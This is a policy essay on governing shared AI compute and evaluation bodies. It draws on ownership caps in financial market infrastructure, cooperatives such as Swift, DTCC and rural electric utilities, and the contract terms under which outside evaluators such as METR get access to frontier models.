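The CFTC left its proposed caps out of the rules it adopted for clearing houses in 2011 and for swap trading venues in 2013. The SEC (2013) asked for more comments on its own proposal, then withdrew it in 2022, citing the time that had passed and changes in the market.

Part of the SEC's plan survived in new form. To limit conflicts of interest, the SEC (2023) capped each member's voting stake in trading venues in its part of the swap market at 20 per cent, but it set no limit for dealers as a class. These rules do not cover clearing houses, for which the SEC relied on independent directors in a separate rule of November 2023. The SEC's part of the market is also small, with about $8.5 trillion in outstanding contracts in late 2022, against roughly $352 trillion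 in the CFTC's.

The 40 per cent limit on large dealers, which would have done most to prevent joint control, did not take effect in either market. This suggests that a cap on a class of owners is much harder to impose on an industry than a cap on any single owner. The limit may still have been a good idea, since neither regulator tried it.

### Four limits and the ways round them

A *cap on one holder* is easy to evade if the holder can use a second company. The Texas exchange's clause on related persons addresses this but does not cover firms that invest separately and have the same interests. When the trading platform Direct Edge was preparing to become an exchange, Knight Capital's stake fell from 38 to 19.9 per cent. The Trade reported that two other trading firms, Citadel and Goldman Sachs, also held 19.9 per cent each. Together the three firms held 59.7 per cent, although each was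 just under 20 per cent.

Parallel holdings can be far more numerous. The owners of MEMX, another US stock exchange, include brokers and banks, according to the Federal Register's *In the Matter of the Application of MEMX LLC for Registration* (2020). When MEMX's parent company raised new capital, a Federal Register notice (2021) confirmed that no owner would hold more than 20 per cent of any class of its units. MEMX's *Form 1 Amendment* (2025) lists the parent's directors. Apart from the chief executive, all 14 represent owners, most of them banks, brokers or trading firms such as JPMorgan, Citadel Securities and Jane Street.

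Users therefore collectively control MEMX's parent, although no single user could. This may do little harm, because the owners compete with one another and all benefit from low trading fees. The exchange's own board must also have at least as many directors from outside the industry as industry representatives. Joint control would be more worrying in an AI testing body, whose owners would all benefit from easier tests.

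A *cap on a class* is aimed at parallel holdings, but its reach depends on how the class is defined. On the CFTC's list, a bank group with $49 billion in assets counted only if it fell into another category, such as swap dealers. Outside investors are a bigger gap. A fund with large stakes in several dealers may share their interests without being a dealer itself. If dealers held 40 per cent and such funds held 11 per cent, together they would have a majority.

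Even 40 per cent may be enough for control if the other owners are small and passive. If holders of only half the remaining shares vote, a class that votes together wins by 40 votes to 30. The CFTC also thought 20 per cent could be enough to control a company with scattered shareholders. It expected dealers to seek control through votes only where ownership was concentrated, but an AI consortium could easily have six rich developers and a hundred small laboratories.

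A *cap on votes alone* lets an institution accept more money from a member without giving that member more formal power. The CFTC proposed no limit on non-voting shares, and MEMX's parent created both voting and non-voting units. Heather Slavkin of the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, objected that someone who owns 5 per cent of a company has real influence with or without a vote. A member that has reached its voting cap can also make an informal agreement with another shareholder. The Texas charter covers unwritten understandings, but the company would still have to find out about them.

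A *duty to sell down* applies to holders who exceed a limit, for example after a merger or the end of a waiver. Its effect depends on who buys the shares. In the Direct Edge deal, another exchange took 31.54 per cent, but J.P. Morgan, one of the large dealers, also increased its stake. An owner forced to sell can look for a friendly buyer or try to delay. The CFTC would have given existing institutions two years, or two regular board elections, to comply with its rules. The Texas exchange's buyback at par value discourages delay more strongly, because the owner loses most of the value of its excess shares.

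None of these limits addresses dependence on the largest customers. The CFTC observed that clearing members had significant control over risk management whether or not they owned the clearing house. In 2010 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange belonged to a listed company with widely spread shareholders, but clearing members' representatives held at least five of the nine seats on its clearing house's risk committee.

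The CFTC therefore also proposed rules for the committees. Public directors would have had 35 per cent of the seats on a clearing house's risk committee, and customers of the clearing members 10 per cent. The equivalent in an AI testing body is the committee that chooses the tests, where developers may hold most of the seats without owning any share of the body.

### Research on ownership and control

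The research the CFTC cited supports its concern about large shareholders better than it supports a cap. One of the studies, by the economists Michael Barclay and Clifford Holderness, examined 63 sales of large blocks of shares in listed US companies between 1978 and 1982. Buyers paid about 20 per cent above the market price on average, which suggests that large shareholders get benefits other shareholders do not. But the study did not test whether limiting such blocks would have helped other shareholders. The CFTC's cost-benefit analysis contained no estimates of its own, and the agency asked the public for data.

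The Justice Department cited studies showing that trading costs fell after US options exchanges began competing in 1999 to list contracts that had previously traded on only one exchange. The studies support the department's view that customers gain from rival venues, but they provide little evidence about ownership because they examined a change in competition.

Baris Serifsoy compared the performance of 28 stock exchanges from 1999 to 2003. Exchanges that had converted from member ownership into shareholder companies were more efficient than member-owned exchanges but had slower productivity growth. Publicly listed exchanges did no better than converted exchanges in which customers remained the dominant owners. The sample was small and covered only five years, so these differences may also reflect size, national rules or when each exchange chose to convert.

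Wenqian Huang found that, among for-profit clearing houses, a 1 per cent increase in a clearing house's own capital was associated with about 0.6 per cent more collateral from its users. This may be because a clearing house takes more care when it has more of its own money to lose. If so, an ownership cap that left it with less capital could weaken its risk control. But the finding is a correlation, and Huang did not compare clearing houses with and without ownership limits.

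None of these studies isolates the effect of a cap. Doing so would be difficult because, according to the SEC, ownership and voting limits are standard across US exchanges, which leaves no obvious comparison group. The case for caps therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on examples such as Direct Edge. Caps make it harder for one firm to take over, but there is no good estimate of how much they improve access, fees or safety.

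### Caps in an AI consortium

In AI, several developers taking control together is probably a greater risk than one doing so alone. If the Frontier Model Forum's six members founded a testing company with a 20 per cent ownership cap, any three of them could still hold 60 per cent of the votes and reject tests that might delay all their releases.

A stricter cap would leave the company with less capital. Suppose it wants to raise $200 million. The six developers can invest any amount, while universities, insurers and foundations can invest $100 million between them. In the table, these other investors put in all their money, and the developers then provide as much of the remaining $100 million as the cap allows.

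| Limit on developers | Developers invest | Total raised | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each | $100m | $200m | 50% |
| 40% together | $67m | $167m | 40% |
| 5% each | $43m | $143m | 30% |

The 5 per cent limit leaves the company $57 million short. With the 20 per cent limit, the company raises the full amount, but the developers could together own more than half of it. If the other investors put in only $50 million, the developers could own 75 per cent.

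Non-voting shares would ease the problem. Under the 40 per cent class cap, the company could sell the developers another $33 million of shares without votes. They would then provide half of the capital but still have only 40 per cent of the votes. Slavkin's objection would apply to these shares too, so the company should ask for all the money at the start, so that developers cannot threaten to withhold a later instalment. The founders could also set the class cap to fall as other investors replace the developers, for example from 40 to 20 per cent over five years.

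The rules would also have to account for ties between the developers. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic and supply it with cloud computing, and Microsoft has similar ties to OpenAI. California's definition of an affiliate depends on control, so a minority investment would not necessarily make two of these firms count as one party. Amazon, Google and Anthropic could then each hold 20 per cent. The Texas exchange's broader clause would cover an agreement between them to vote together, but not a shared interest in Anthropic's success. A consortium could instead count any two members' stakes together if one owns more than, say, 10 per cent of the other.

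A non-profit testing body has no shares to limit, but its charter could limit contributions instead, for example by barring any one developer from providing more than 10 per cent of the annual budget and developers as a group from providing more than 40 per cent. It should count donated computing at its market price, because otherwise a cloud company could appear to give nothing while supplying all the machines that run the tests. The body would still need a second supplier, because a cap on donations would not keep the tests running if the first supplier withdrew.

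## What happens when users own the infrastructure?

Ownership caps are meant to protect a facility from its largest users. But users own some important institutions outright, including the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. User ownership has lasted for decades in some industries and ended in others, and the reasons help show where it might suit AI.

### Why users become owners

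The best-known explanation comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, in *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006). He defines a firm's owners as the people who have the right both to control it and to receive its net earnings. Owners nearly always deal with the firm in some other way too, as customers, workers, suppliers or lenders. In this view, an ordinary company is a kind of cooperative whose members supply capital.

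Dealing with a firm by contract can be costly. The firm may be the only supplier, or its customers may have built their own systems around it and be unable to leave when it raises its prices. Customers may also be unable to judge what they are buying. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers could not tell what was in commercial fertiliser, and some makers took advantage of this, so farmers set up cooperatives to make their own. Investor-owned firms won the business back once quality became easier to check, partly because of federal disclosure rules.

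Owning a firm has costs too. Owners have to supervise managers, bear risk and agree with one another. Hansmann expects ownership to go to the group j for which the total

G(j) + K(1,j) + K(2,j) + … + K(n,j)

is lowest. G(j) is the cost of governing the firm when group j owns it, and K(i,j) is the cost of dealing by contract with group i under that ownership. Suppose a computing centre deals with investors, universities and start-ups, and the yearly costs in millions of dollars are as follows.

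| Owners | Governing | Contracts with investors | Contracts with universities | Contracts with start-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Universities | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Universities and start-ups | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The universities should own the centre alone. Bringing in the start-ups would save $3 million in contracting costs but add $4 million in governing costs, because the two groups would disagree about what to buy and whom to serve.

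Hansmann thinks the difficulty of making joint decisions matters a great deal in practice. Two or three owners with different interests can usually negotiate, but firms with many owners almost always restrict ownership to one class of people with similar interests. Farmers' marketing cooperatives, for example, typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risk. He acknowledges that he is relying on casual observation and that systematic evidence is lacking.

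### When votes go wrong and when profits do

In *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore used a formal model to compare members' cooperatives with outside ownership. They found that a cooperative becomes relatively less efficient as competition increases and as its members' interests become more skewed, meaning that a few members care much more about a decision than the rest. Each member has one vote, so the cooperative does what the median member wants. An outside owner seeks profit, which depends on the marginal customer, the one who would leave if the price rose slightly.

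Voting can block a purchase that is worth more to the members than it costs. Suppose five laboratories own a computing centre and split its costs equally. New chips would cost $10 million, or $2 million per laboratory. The chips would be worth $1 million each to laboratories A and B, $1.5 million to C, $6 million to D and $8 million to E. The total benefit would be $17.5 million, but A, B and C outvote D and E and block the purchase. An outside owner could buy the chips, charge D and E $5.5 million each to use them, and make a profit.

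Outside ownership fails in a different case. Each of the five laboratories is willing to pay up to $10 million a year for the centre's present service, and the owner charges all of them that price. A faster internal network would cost $10 million a year and be worth $1 million to A and $3 million to each of the others, or $13 million in all. If the owner raises the price to $11 million, everyone stays and revenue rises by $5 million. At $13 million, A leaves and revenue rises by $2 million. Neither increase covers the cost of the network, so the owner does not build it. If the laboratories owned the centre and split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million. B, C, D and E would each gain $1 million and would outvote A.

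Hart and Moore (1998), in *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*, showed that under perfect competition an outside owner makes the efficient decision and a cooperative typically does not. A cooperative with lower costs than its rivals can use the savings to shield its members from competitive pressure, for instance by keeping an outdated service that most of them like. But they also showed that if all members rank the options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the efficient one, while an outside owner typically makes an inefficient choice.

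The model assumes that members have private information that stops them from renegotiating once they know what they have to decide. Without that obstacle, D and E in the chip example could pay the other three $2.5 million in compensation and still gain $7.5 million between them. Five laboratories could probably reach such a deal, but 500 could not. Charging for the new chips by use, instead of splitting the cost equally, would avoid the dispute.

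Stock exchanges have followed the pattern that Hart and Moore describe. Brokers long owned them jointly, because trading tends to concentrate in one place and an outside owner could have charged high fees. Hansmann attributes their conversion into investor-owned companies to new trading technology, which exposed the exchanges to more competition. Pirrong, in *Electronic Exchanges Are Inevitable and Beneficial*, argued that member ownership suited in-person trading on a floor but not electronic trading; brokers who earned their living on the floor had a reason to vote against the change.

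### Swift: ownership that follows use

Swift, a Belgian cooperative founded in 1973, carries standardised financial messages, such as payment orders, between more than 11,000 organisations. Under its by-laws (Swift, 2024), a member's shares are proportional to what it pays for network services. The board recalculates the shares at least every three years. Members whose use has fallen hand shares back, and those whose use has grown must buy more.

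A new Swift shareholder starts with one share. A smaller user can decline to become a shareholder, but must join once its use would entitle it to five shares. The price has been €10,460 a share since June 2026, so five shares cost €52,300. Use by a member's registered subsidiaries counts towards the member's shares. Members cannot sell shares to one another except as part of a merger or similar restructuring, so nobody can take over Swift by buying up shares.

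Each paid Swift share carries one vote at the general meeting, but shareholders from any one country may together cast at most 20 per cent of the votes. Swift also allocates up to 25 board seats by country, ranking countries by the shares their members hold.

| Countries, by rank | Directors | Total seats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Two each | 12 |
| 7 to 16 | One each | 10 |
| All others | One for each group of countries that agree on a candidate | At most 3 |

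Each director has one vote, so the country with the most shares has 8 per cent of the votes on a full board, the same as the country ranked sixth. The six largest together have 12 votes, one short of a majority. But the board can meet with 60 per cent of its members, so the six could win a vote if enough other directors stayed away without appointing a proxy. A compute consortium that ranked companies in the same way would also give its six largest users 12 seats.

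Swift's share formula redistributes power among its members. The reallocation described in Swift's *Share Re-Allocation and Board Changes* (2015) moved about 10 per cent of the shares and changed which jurisdictions had directors. According to a newspaper report cited by TASS, Russia's traffic had grown to thirteenth place, enough to nominate a director. Russia was facing possible disconnection from Swift at the time. An automatic rule protects members from exclusion by a hostile majority, but it also gives seats to members whom the others may distrust.

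Users in small countries have much less influence. American Banker's *SWIFT Appoints Seven New Board Members* reported that, after an earlier reallocation, a director from India joined the board to represent several Asian countries together. Small users still benefit because they can reach every bank on the network, but they have little say in what it charges or builds. The banks' own customers have no say, since every director must work for a shareholder or a related organisation.

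### DTCC: ownership as a condition of use

The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) owns the main US clearing houses for shares and bonds, along with the depository that records who holds them. Firms that use its core services must own DTCC shares in proportion to their use, according to a DTCC notice to participants (2024). For most of its other services, buying shares is optional, and users of certain minor services cannot buy them. Core users must buy any shares that firms with a choice decline.

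About 263 firms owned DTCC shares before the 2024 reallocation, and the company expected about 20 more to join them. The roughly 50,900 shares had a formula price of $59,327.12 each, which valued the company at about $3 billion. A firm with 1 per cent of the use had to hold about $30 million of shares, and DTCC's policy is to pay no dividend on them. The shares are therefore a cost of using the service, and in return owners get a say in its quality and fees. Compulsory purchases also stop a heavy user from leaving the investment to everyone else.

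DTCC based the 2024 reallocation on three years of use, whereas Swift counts only the calendar year before each reallocation. The difference would matter for AI compute, where one training run can account for most of a year's use. Suppose a developer uses 30 per cent of a cluster's hours in one year and none in the next two. If the cluster's total hours stay the same, the developer's three-year average is about 10 per cent. If only the busy year counted, the developer would keep 30 per cent of the shares until the next reallocation, despite no longer using the cluster.

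Shareholding firms elect all the directors except two. The New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, elect one each through special shares that carry no other rights. An AI consortium could use such shares to give a safety institute a seat on the board.

### Why Visa and Mastercard left their banks' hands

Bank of America created the card network that became Visa and licensed other banks to issue the cards. The licensees worried that Bank of America could exploit them once they had built a business around its brand. Hansmann explains that this fear was limiting the network's growth, so Bank of America sold Visa to the banks that used it. The banks behind Mastercard owned it jointly from the start.

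A similar problem could arise if a frontier developer rented out its own cluster to other AI companies. A start-up might hesitate to design its software around machines controlled by a competitor, even if the first contract was generous. If the developer sold the cluster to its users, the extra business might outweigh what it lost by giving up control.

Joint ownership created a new problem because many banks belonged to both Visa and Mastercard and helped govern both, which reduced their incentive to make the two networks compete. Merchants also objected that rival banks were jointly setting the fees that shops paid on card sales. US courts had already struck down rules that stopped member banks from issuing certain rival cards when Mastercard sold shares to the public in 2006, followed by Visa in 2008. Hansmann attributes Mastercard's conversion to the threat of antitrust enforcement over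 the overlapping ownership. The shares the banks kept let them elect a minority of directors but carried no general vote, although Hansmann writes that the banks kept voting control.

The card networks were thriving when the banks gave up ownership of them, and most banks kept issuing the same cards. User ownership had ended the banks' dependence on Bank of America, but it became a legal liability once the networks were large. AI developers that jointly owned an essential cluster or testing body could face the same legal objection even if they ran it well.

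### Equal votes in electric cooperatives

Swift and DTCC give heavy users more votes. US rural electric cooperatives are closer to equal voting, though many give one vote per electricity meter rather than per person. They supply 42 million people (Smith, 2026, *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives*). Private utilities had thought farms too unprofitable to connect, so from 1936 the federal government lent money to farmers who formed cooperatives. The share of farms without electricity fell from 96.8 per cent in 1925 to 10 per cent in 1950.

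The cooperatives clearly succeeded at their original task, though with a lot of government help. Most still have a tax exemption, so their survival is weaker evidence of efficiency than an unsubsidised firm's would be. Most states also regulate them lightly, on the assumption that customers who own a utility will stop it from exploiting them. In 2020 only seven states could fully regulate how they served their members.

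That assumption depends on members taking part. ILSR's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), an article from a US group that campaigns for local ownership, used government data for 2006 to 2011 and found that more than 70 per cent of the cooperatives had an average turnout below 10 per cent. Participation is low in other cooperatives too. Oklahoma State University Extension's *How Democratic Is Your Cooperative* cites a study that found average participation of just over 6 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent in US municipal elections.

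Low turnout does not prove that members are unhappy. MPR News' *Connexus Energy board challengers lose election with low voter turnout* (2019) reported that fewer than 10 per cent of members returned ballots at Connexus Energy in Minnesota in 2019, which its leaders attributed to satisfaction. But one challenger won 46 per cent of the vote, so many of those who voted wanted a change. The chair of the cooperative on the Hawaiian island of Kauai told ILSR that turnout there rises when prices are high. He also thought that some members might not vote because they felt powerless or did not understand the business.

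Managers and sitting directors can also make themselves hard to remove. Smith lists proxy voting, obstructing challengers and suppressing votes among the practices that protect boards. In 2009, Randy Wilson needed more than 500 signatures to stand for the board of Jackson Energy, a Kentucky cooperative where no director had faced an opponent in its 71-year history. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxies, which let one member vote on another's behalf, and gave them to people at the meeting to use as they saw fit. Wilson lost by 740 votes to 151.

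High turnout can be misleading too. One Missouri cooperative regularly reported turnout above 90 per cent, but its rules let a board committee cast votes on behalf of members who had once used a proxy and had not returned a ballot in the current election. At Pedernales in Texas, according to ILSR, a member who wanted to speak to the board could not find out the directors' names. A financial scandal, press coverage and lawsuits eventually forced the leaders out, and their successors opened the records and elections.

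*Democracy and Dysfunction* (Jeter, Thomas and Wells, 2018) describes the result as a separation of ownership and control, a problem that scholars usually associate with large listed companies. Members' formal rights still have some value, however. Jackson Energy banned proxies soon after Wilson's defeat, and a newcomer beat a sitting director there in 2013. Kauai's cooperative lets members vote by phone, online or by post, publishes candidates' videos and has an outside agency count the ballots. Its turnout averaged 31 per cent, among the highest in the country. Small, remote cooperatives like Kauai's tend to have higher turnout anyway, so its procedures may explain only part of the difference.

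Members seem to participate more when they have more at stake. A survey by the UW Center for Cooperatives (2025) found the highest engagement in worker-owned cooperatives. Only about 48 per cent of the cooperatives surveyed let members attend board meetings, which limits what even interested members can learn.

An AI consortium would have professional organisations as members instead of households, so more of them would probably vote. But supervising managers takes more than voting. Suppose it takes $20,000 of staff time to examine a supplier contract, and doing so would save the consortium $1 million. A laboratory that pays 0.5 per cent of the costs would gain only $5,000, so it would leave the job to others. A developer that pays 30 per cent would gain $300,000, so it would examine the contract. Its staff would then know more than anyone else about how the consortium spends its money. Paying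 for an independent auditor out of the common budget would help give the small laboratories that knowledge, which equal votes would not.

### Would user ownership suit AI compute?

These histories suggest that user ownership works best when there are many users with similar needs, the technology is fairly stable, and no member can leave and build its own facility. But these are a few well-known cases, not a random sample, and none of the conditions is absolute. Swift, for example, has lasted through five decades of change in computing.

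Having *many users* helps prevent any one of them from dominating. Universities and start-ups could easily supply enough members for a compute cooperative, but if shares were allocated by use, a few frontier developers might still own most of it. Swift's limit on directors per country shows how to weaken the link between use and control without ignoring use altogether. A cooperative can also have too many members, as the electric cooperatives show, because each member then has little reason to monitor the managers.

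Members' needs differ more in computing than in payment messages. A university that trains small models wants to run many short jobs on cheap chips, while a start-up building a large model needs hundreds of the newest chips at once. A cooperative could follow the farmers' example and specialise, perhaps by serving only academic research or only small firms that adapt existing models. This would make votes less contentious but would also leave more chips idle, because similar members tend to be busy at the same time.

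*Technology* is the most serious obstacle. A compute cooperative has to replace its chips every few years, and each purchase could set a satisfied majority against a minority that needs something faster. Compulsory contributions in proportion to use, as at DTCC, would help raise the money, and charging separately for new chips would reduce the arguments. Where commercial cloud companies compete strongly to rent out similar machines, Hart and Moore's results favour an outside owner. A cooperative has more to offer where machines are scarce, prices are well above cost, or suppliers refuse certain kinds of research.

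Frontier developers can leave a consortium much more easily than other members. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already run large data centres, so they could threaten to withdraw from a shared one without harming their main business. Few universities could do the same. A bank that left Swift would lose a standard way to reach thousands of others, whereas a developer with its own cluster can train a model without anyone else's machines.

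User ownership therefore looks most promising for a compute consortium of universities, public laboratories and small companies that do similar work. Frontier developers could still supply machines or buy spare hours. Without the developers' capital, the cluster could be considerably smaller, but the members would not depend on a co-owner that doesn't need them.

### Why a tested developer is not an ordinary customer

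An evaluation body has two groups of users. Developers submit models for testing, while insurers, ministries, hospitals and other buyers rely on the results. There are few frontier developers but far more organisations that might rely on a test.

Developers all want tests that are quick, cheap and predictable, and these shared needs would make a body they owned easy to govern. But this similarity is an advantage only if the owners bear the consequences of their decisions, and much of the harm from a lenient test may fall on the public.

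Hansmann's formula leaves out such harm because it counts only the costs to groups that deal with the firm. Suppose a stricter test would cost each of six developers $5 million in delays but reduce the expected damage from accidents by $200 million, of which the developers together would bear $10 million. The developers would reject the test unanimously because it would cost them $30 million and save them only $10 million. Society would lose a net benefit of $170 million. In the example of the computing centre, D and E could compensate the members who voted against them, but members of the public who might be harmed by an accident take no part in such a negotiation, and most don't know that they are the ones who would be harmed.

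Developers have some reason to be strict, since one company's accident could damage the whole industry's reputation. But shared reputation has not made user ownership common in fast food, where one bad restaurant also hurts the others. Hansmann suggests that restaurant owners who jointly owned the brand would find it too hard to punish one another, especially by expulsion. He infers this from the pattern of ownership, and the explanation is untested. If he is right, developers who jointly owned a testing body would struggle to fail a fellow owner's most valuable model.

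Testing technology also changes quickly. Questions leak and models gain new abilities, so a test that was hard last year may no longer distinguish between models. Developers whose models pass the current test would have little reason to vote for a harder one. Computing centres have a similar problem with old chips, but their members notice slow machines, while an outdated safety test may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

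A developer can also leave a testing body and test its own models or hire someone else. If governments or large customers accepted only the shared body's results, a developer would lose as much by leaving as a bank would by leaving Swift. But if they accepted any certificate, the body could keep its members only by remaining convenient for them.

Those who rely on the test results could own the evaluation body instead. An insurer that pays for accidents, or a hospital that uses a model, has a much stronger interest in accurate tests than the developer does. But their needs differ widely, and each might leave supervision to the others, as most members of electric cooperatives do. They also don't represent everyone at risk, since an accident can harm people with no connection to the model's buyers.

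Hansmann sees a case for a non-profit with no owners when the people who need protection are too scattered to act as owners. Those who control it are not allowed to take its surplus, so they gain less from cheating the people it serves. His examples are famine relief charities and some nursing homes. But a non-profit can carry on long after it has stopped being useful, because its managers gain nothing by selling or closing it. This is a reason to have outsiders review an AI evaluation body's methods on a fixed schedule.

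Developers could still jointly own some of the testing equipment, such as secure computers for holding unreleased models or software for running large numbers of tests. They suffer directly if that equipment is slow or leaks their secrets, so their interests as owners are much closer to everyone else's. The body that chooses the tests and decides who has passed could use the equipment under contract, as long as the developers could not switch it off during a dispute.

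## Can a contract secure access without ownership?

A consortium can give an organisation access without selling it a share. In the hypothetical Tarn cluster, the start-up gets 30 per cent of the machine time by contract. It needs no capital beyond its fee, and an equally small rival could sign the same contract next year. Under DTCC's rules, a member that tripled its use would have to buy more shares and would gain votes with them. A developer that rents more time gains no shares or votes, so the founders don't need to cap its ownership.

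A contract is often the only way for a tester to get access to an unreleased model. A university can buy a share of a cluster, but a frontier developer is unlikely to sell a tester a share of a model, and a tester who owned a share would be a poor judge of the model.

### What the owner decides when the contract is silent

The main objection comes from the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) and Hart and John Moore extended in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990). An access contract normally leaves residual control with the owner. This affects users long before any dispute, because they have to decide how much to invest in work that depends on someone else's asset.

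Suppose Tarn's start-up could spend $5 million adapting its software to the cluster. The result would be worth $8 million if it ran on Tarn's new chips but only $1 million if it had to run elsewhere. The contract doesn't mention new chips. Once the start-up has spent the money, Tarn's board can demand an extra fee. If the two sides split the $7 million at stake equally, the start-up pays $3.5 million and loses $0.5 million overall. It foresees this and does not adapt the software, although doing so would have created $3 million of value. With an equal split, a user invests only if

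(V + W) ÷ 2 > I,

where V is the value of the work with access, W is its value without access and I is the cost. The investment is worthwhile for the two sides together whenever V > I.

A clause fixing the fee for new chips at $1 million would solve the problem, because the start-up would gain $2 million. The start-up could also solve it by owning the cluster, but the engineers who run Tarn might then hesitate to invest in improvements that the start-up could exploit. In this theory, control should go to the party whose investment matters most, which may not be the user.

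The theory is less worrying where users have alternatives. If several operators rent out similar machines, W is close to V and a threat to withhold access has little force. An operator that exploits one customer may also lose others. But each developer is the only source of access to its own unreleased models, so testers have much less protection. A testing team that has learned a developer's internal tools and passed its security checks loses much of the benefit of that work if the developer ends the arrangement. The team therefore has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if its contract lets it publish whatever it likes.

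### The terms of a real access right

A well-drafted contract can close many of the gaps. Nine terms matter most, and one weak term can make an access right fail even if the other eight are strong.

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "The model", with no version named | The version due for release, with and without its safeguards, plus relevant records |
| Notice | Access starts when the developer is ready | Access starts a fixed time before release |
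| Equal treatment | The owner may favour some users | Users of the same kind get the same attempts, hours and data |
| Price | The owner may change it | A published fee or formula |
| Length | One release | Several years, including new models or chips |
| Security | Whatever the owner requires | Rules agreed in advance and no stricter than the risk justifies |
| Publication | Only with the owner's consent | The tester decides, and the owner may remove only listed kinds of information |
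| Ending | At any time, for any reason | Only for a serious breach, after notice |
| Disputes | The owner decides | An independent arbitrator decides by a deadline |

A weak clause for an evaluation agreement might read:

> The Developer will give the Tester reasonable access to its models where practicable. The Tester will not publish findings without the Developer's consent. Either party may end this agreement at any time.

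The developer could keep this promise by offering an old model for an afternoon. A stronger clause would be:

> At least 30 days before releasing a model, the Developer will give the Tester the version it intends to release, with and without safeguards. The Tester decides what to publish. The Developer may remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and the Tester may disclose each removal. The Developer may end this agreement only for a serious breach. An arbitrator will settle disputes within 15 days, and access will continue meanwhile.

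Even this leaves "new model" undefined, so a developer could release a series of "updates" and never trigger the 30 days. It also lacks a good remedy, because a tester that gets access late may lose no money, and a court would then have little to award it. A duty to postpone the release until the tester has had its 30 days would be more effective than damages.

### Testing by permission

Most outside testers work on much weaker terms. Companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026). In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported.

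The non-profit METR, which evaluates frontier models, has worked with developers for years on this basis. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement that described informal pilot tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and said METR did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. Secrecy can make such arrangements hard for outsiders to follow. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer it belongs to, and they discuss it by codename. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but the public may not learn that a test is under way or that a developer has cut one short.

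The right to publish has caused the most open conflict. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon took a similar position. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second idea would make it harder to compare developers.

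Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that familiar evaluators controlled their own methods and conclusions. It did reserve the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, the developer can use such a term to block a whole report.

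Anthropic published better terms on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
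| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly | None named |
| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

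These terms are strong on scope and publication, but CNA's account mentions no fixed length and no limit on Anthropic's right to end the arrangement. The tiers also give the least freedom to the evaluators with the least standing. SecureBio needs approval to publish its review of one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, and Anthropic will consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards. Even if Anthropic handles this fairly, SecureBio knows that its next level of access depends on the company it is reviewing.

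### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's most detailed work on Anthropic so far began before the October arrangement and ran under separate terms. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

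For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the company's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI. It concluded that, overall, the public report understated the acceleration. An evaluator limited to public documents could hardly have found that understatement.

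Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, however. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

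Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument is serious because a race between developers is one of the dangers METR was investigating. But a company can also use it to withhold the evidence that the public most needs someone else to check.

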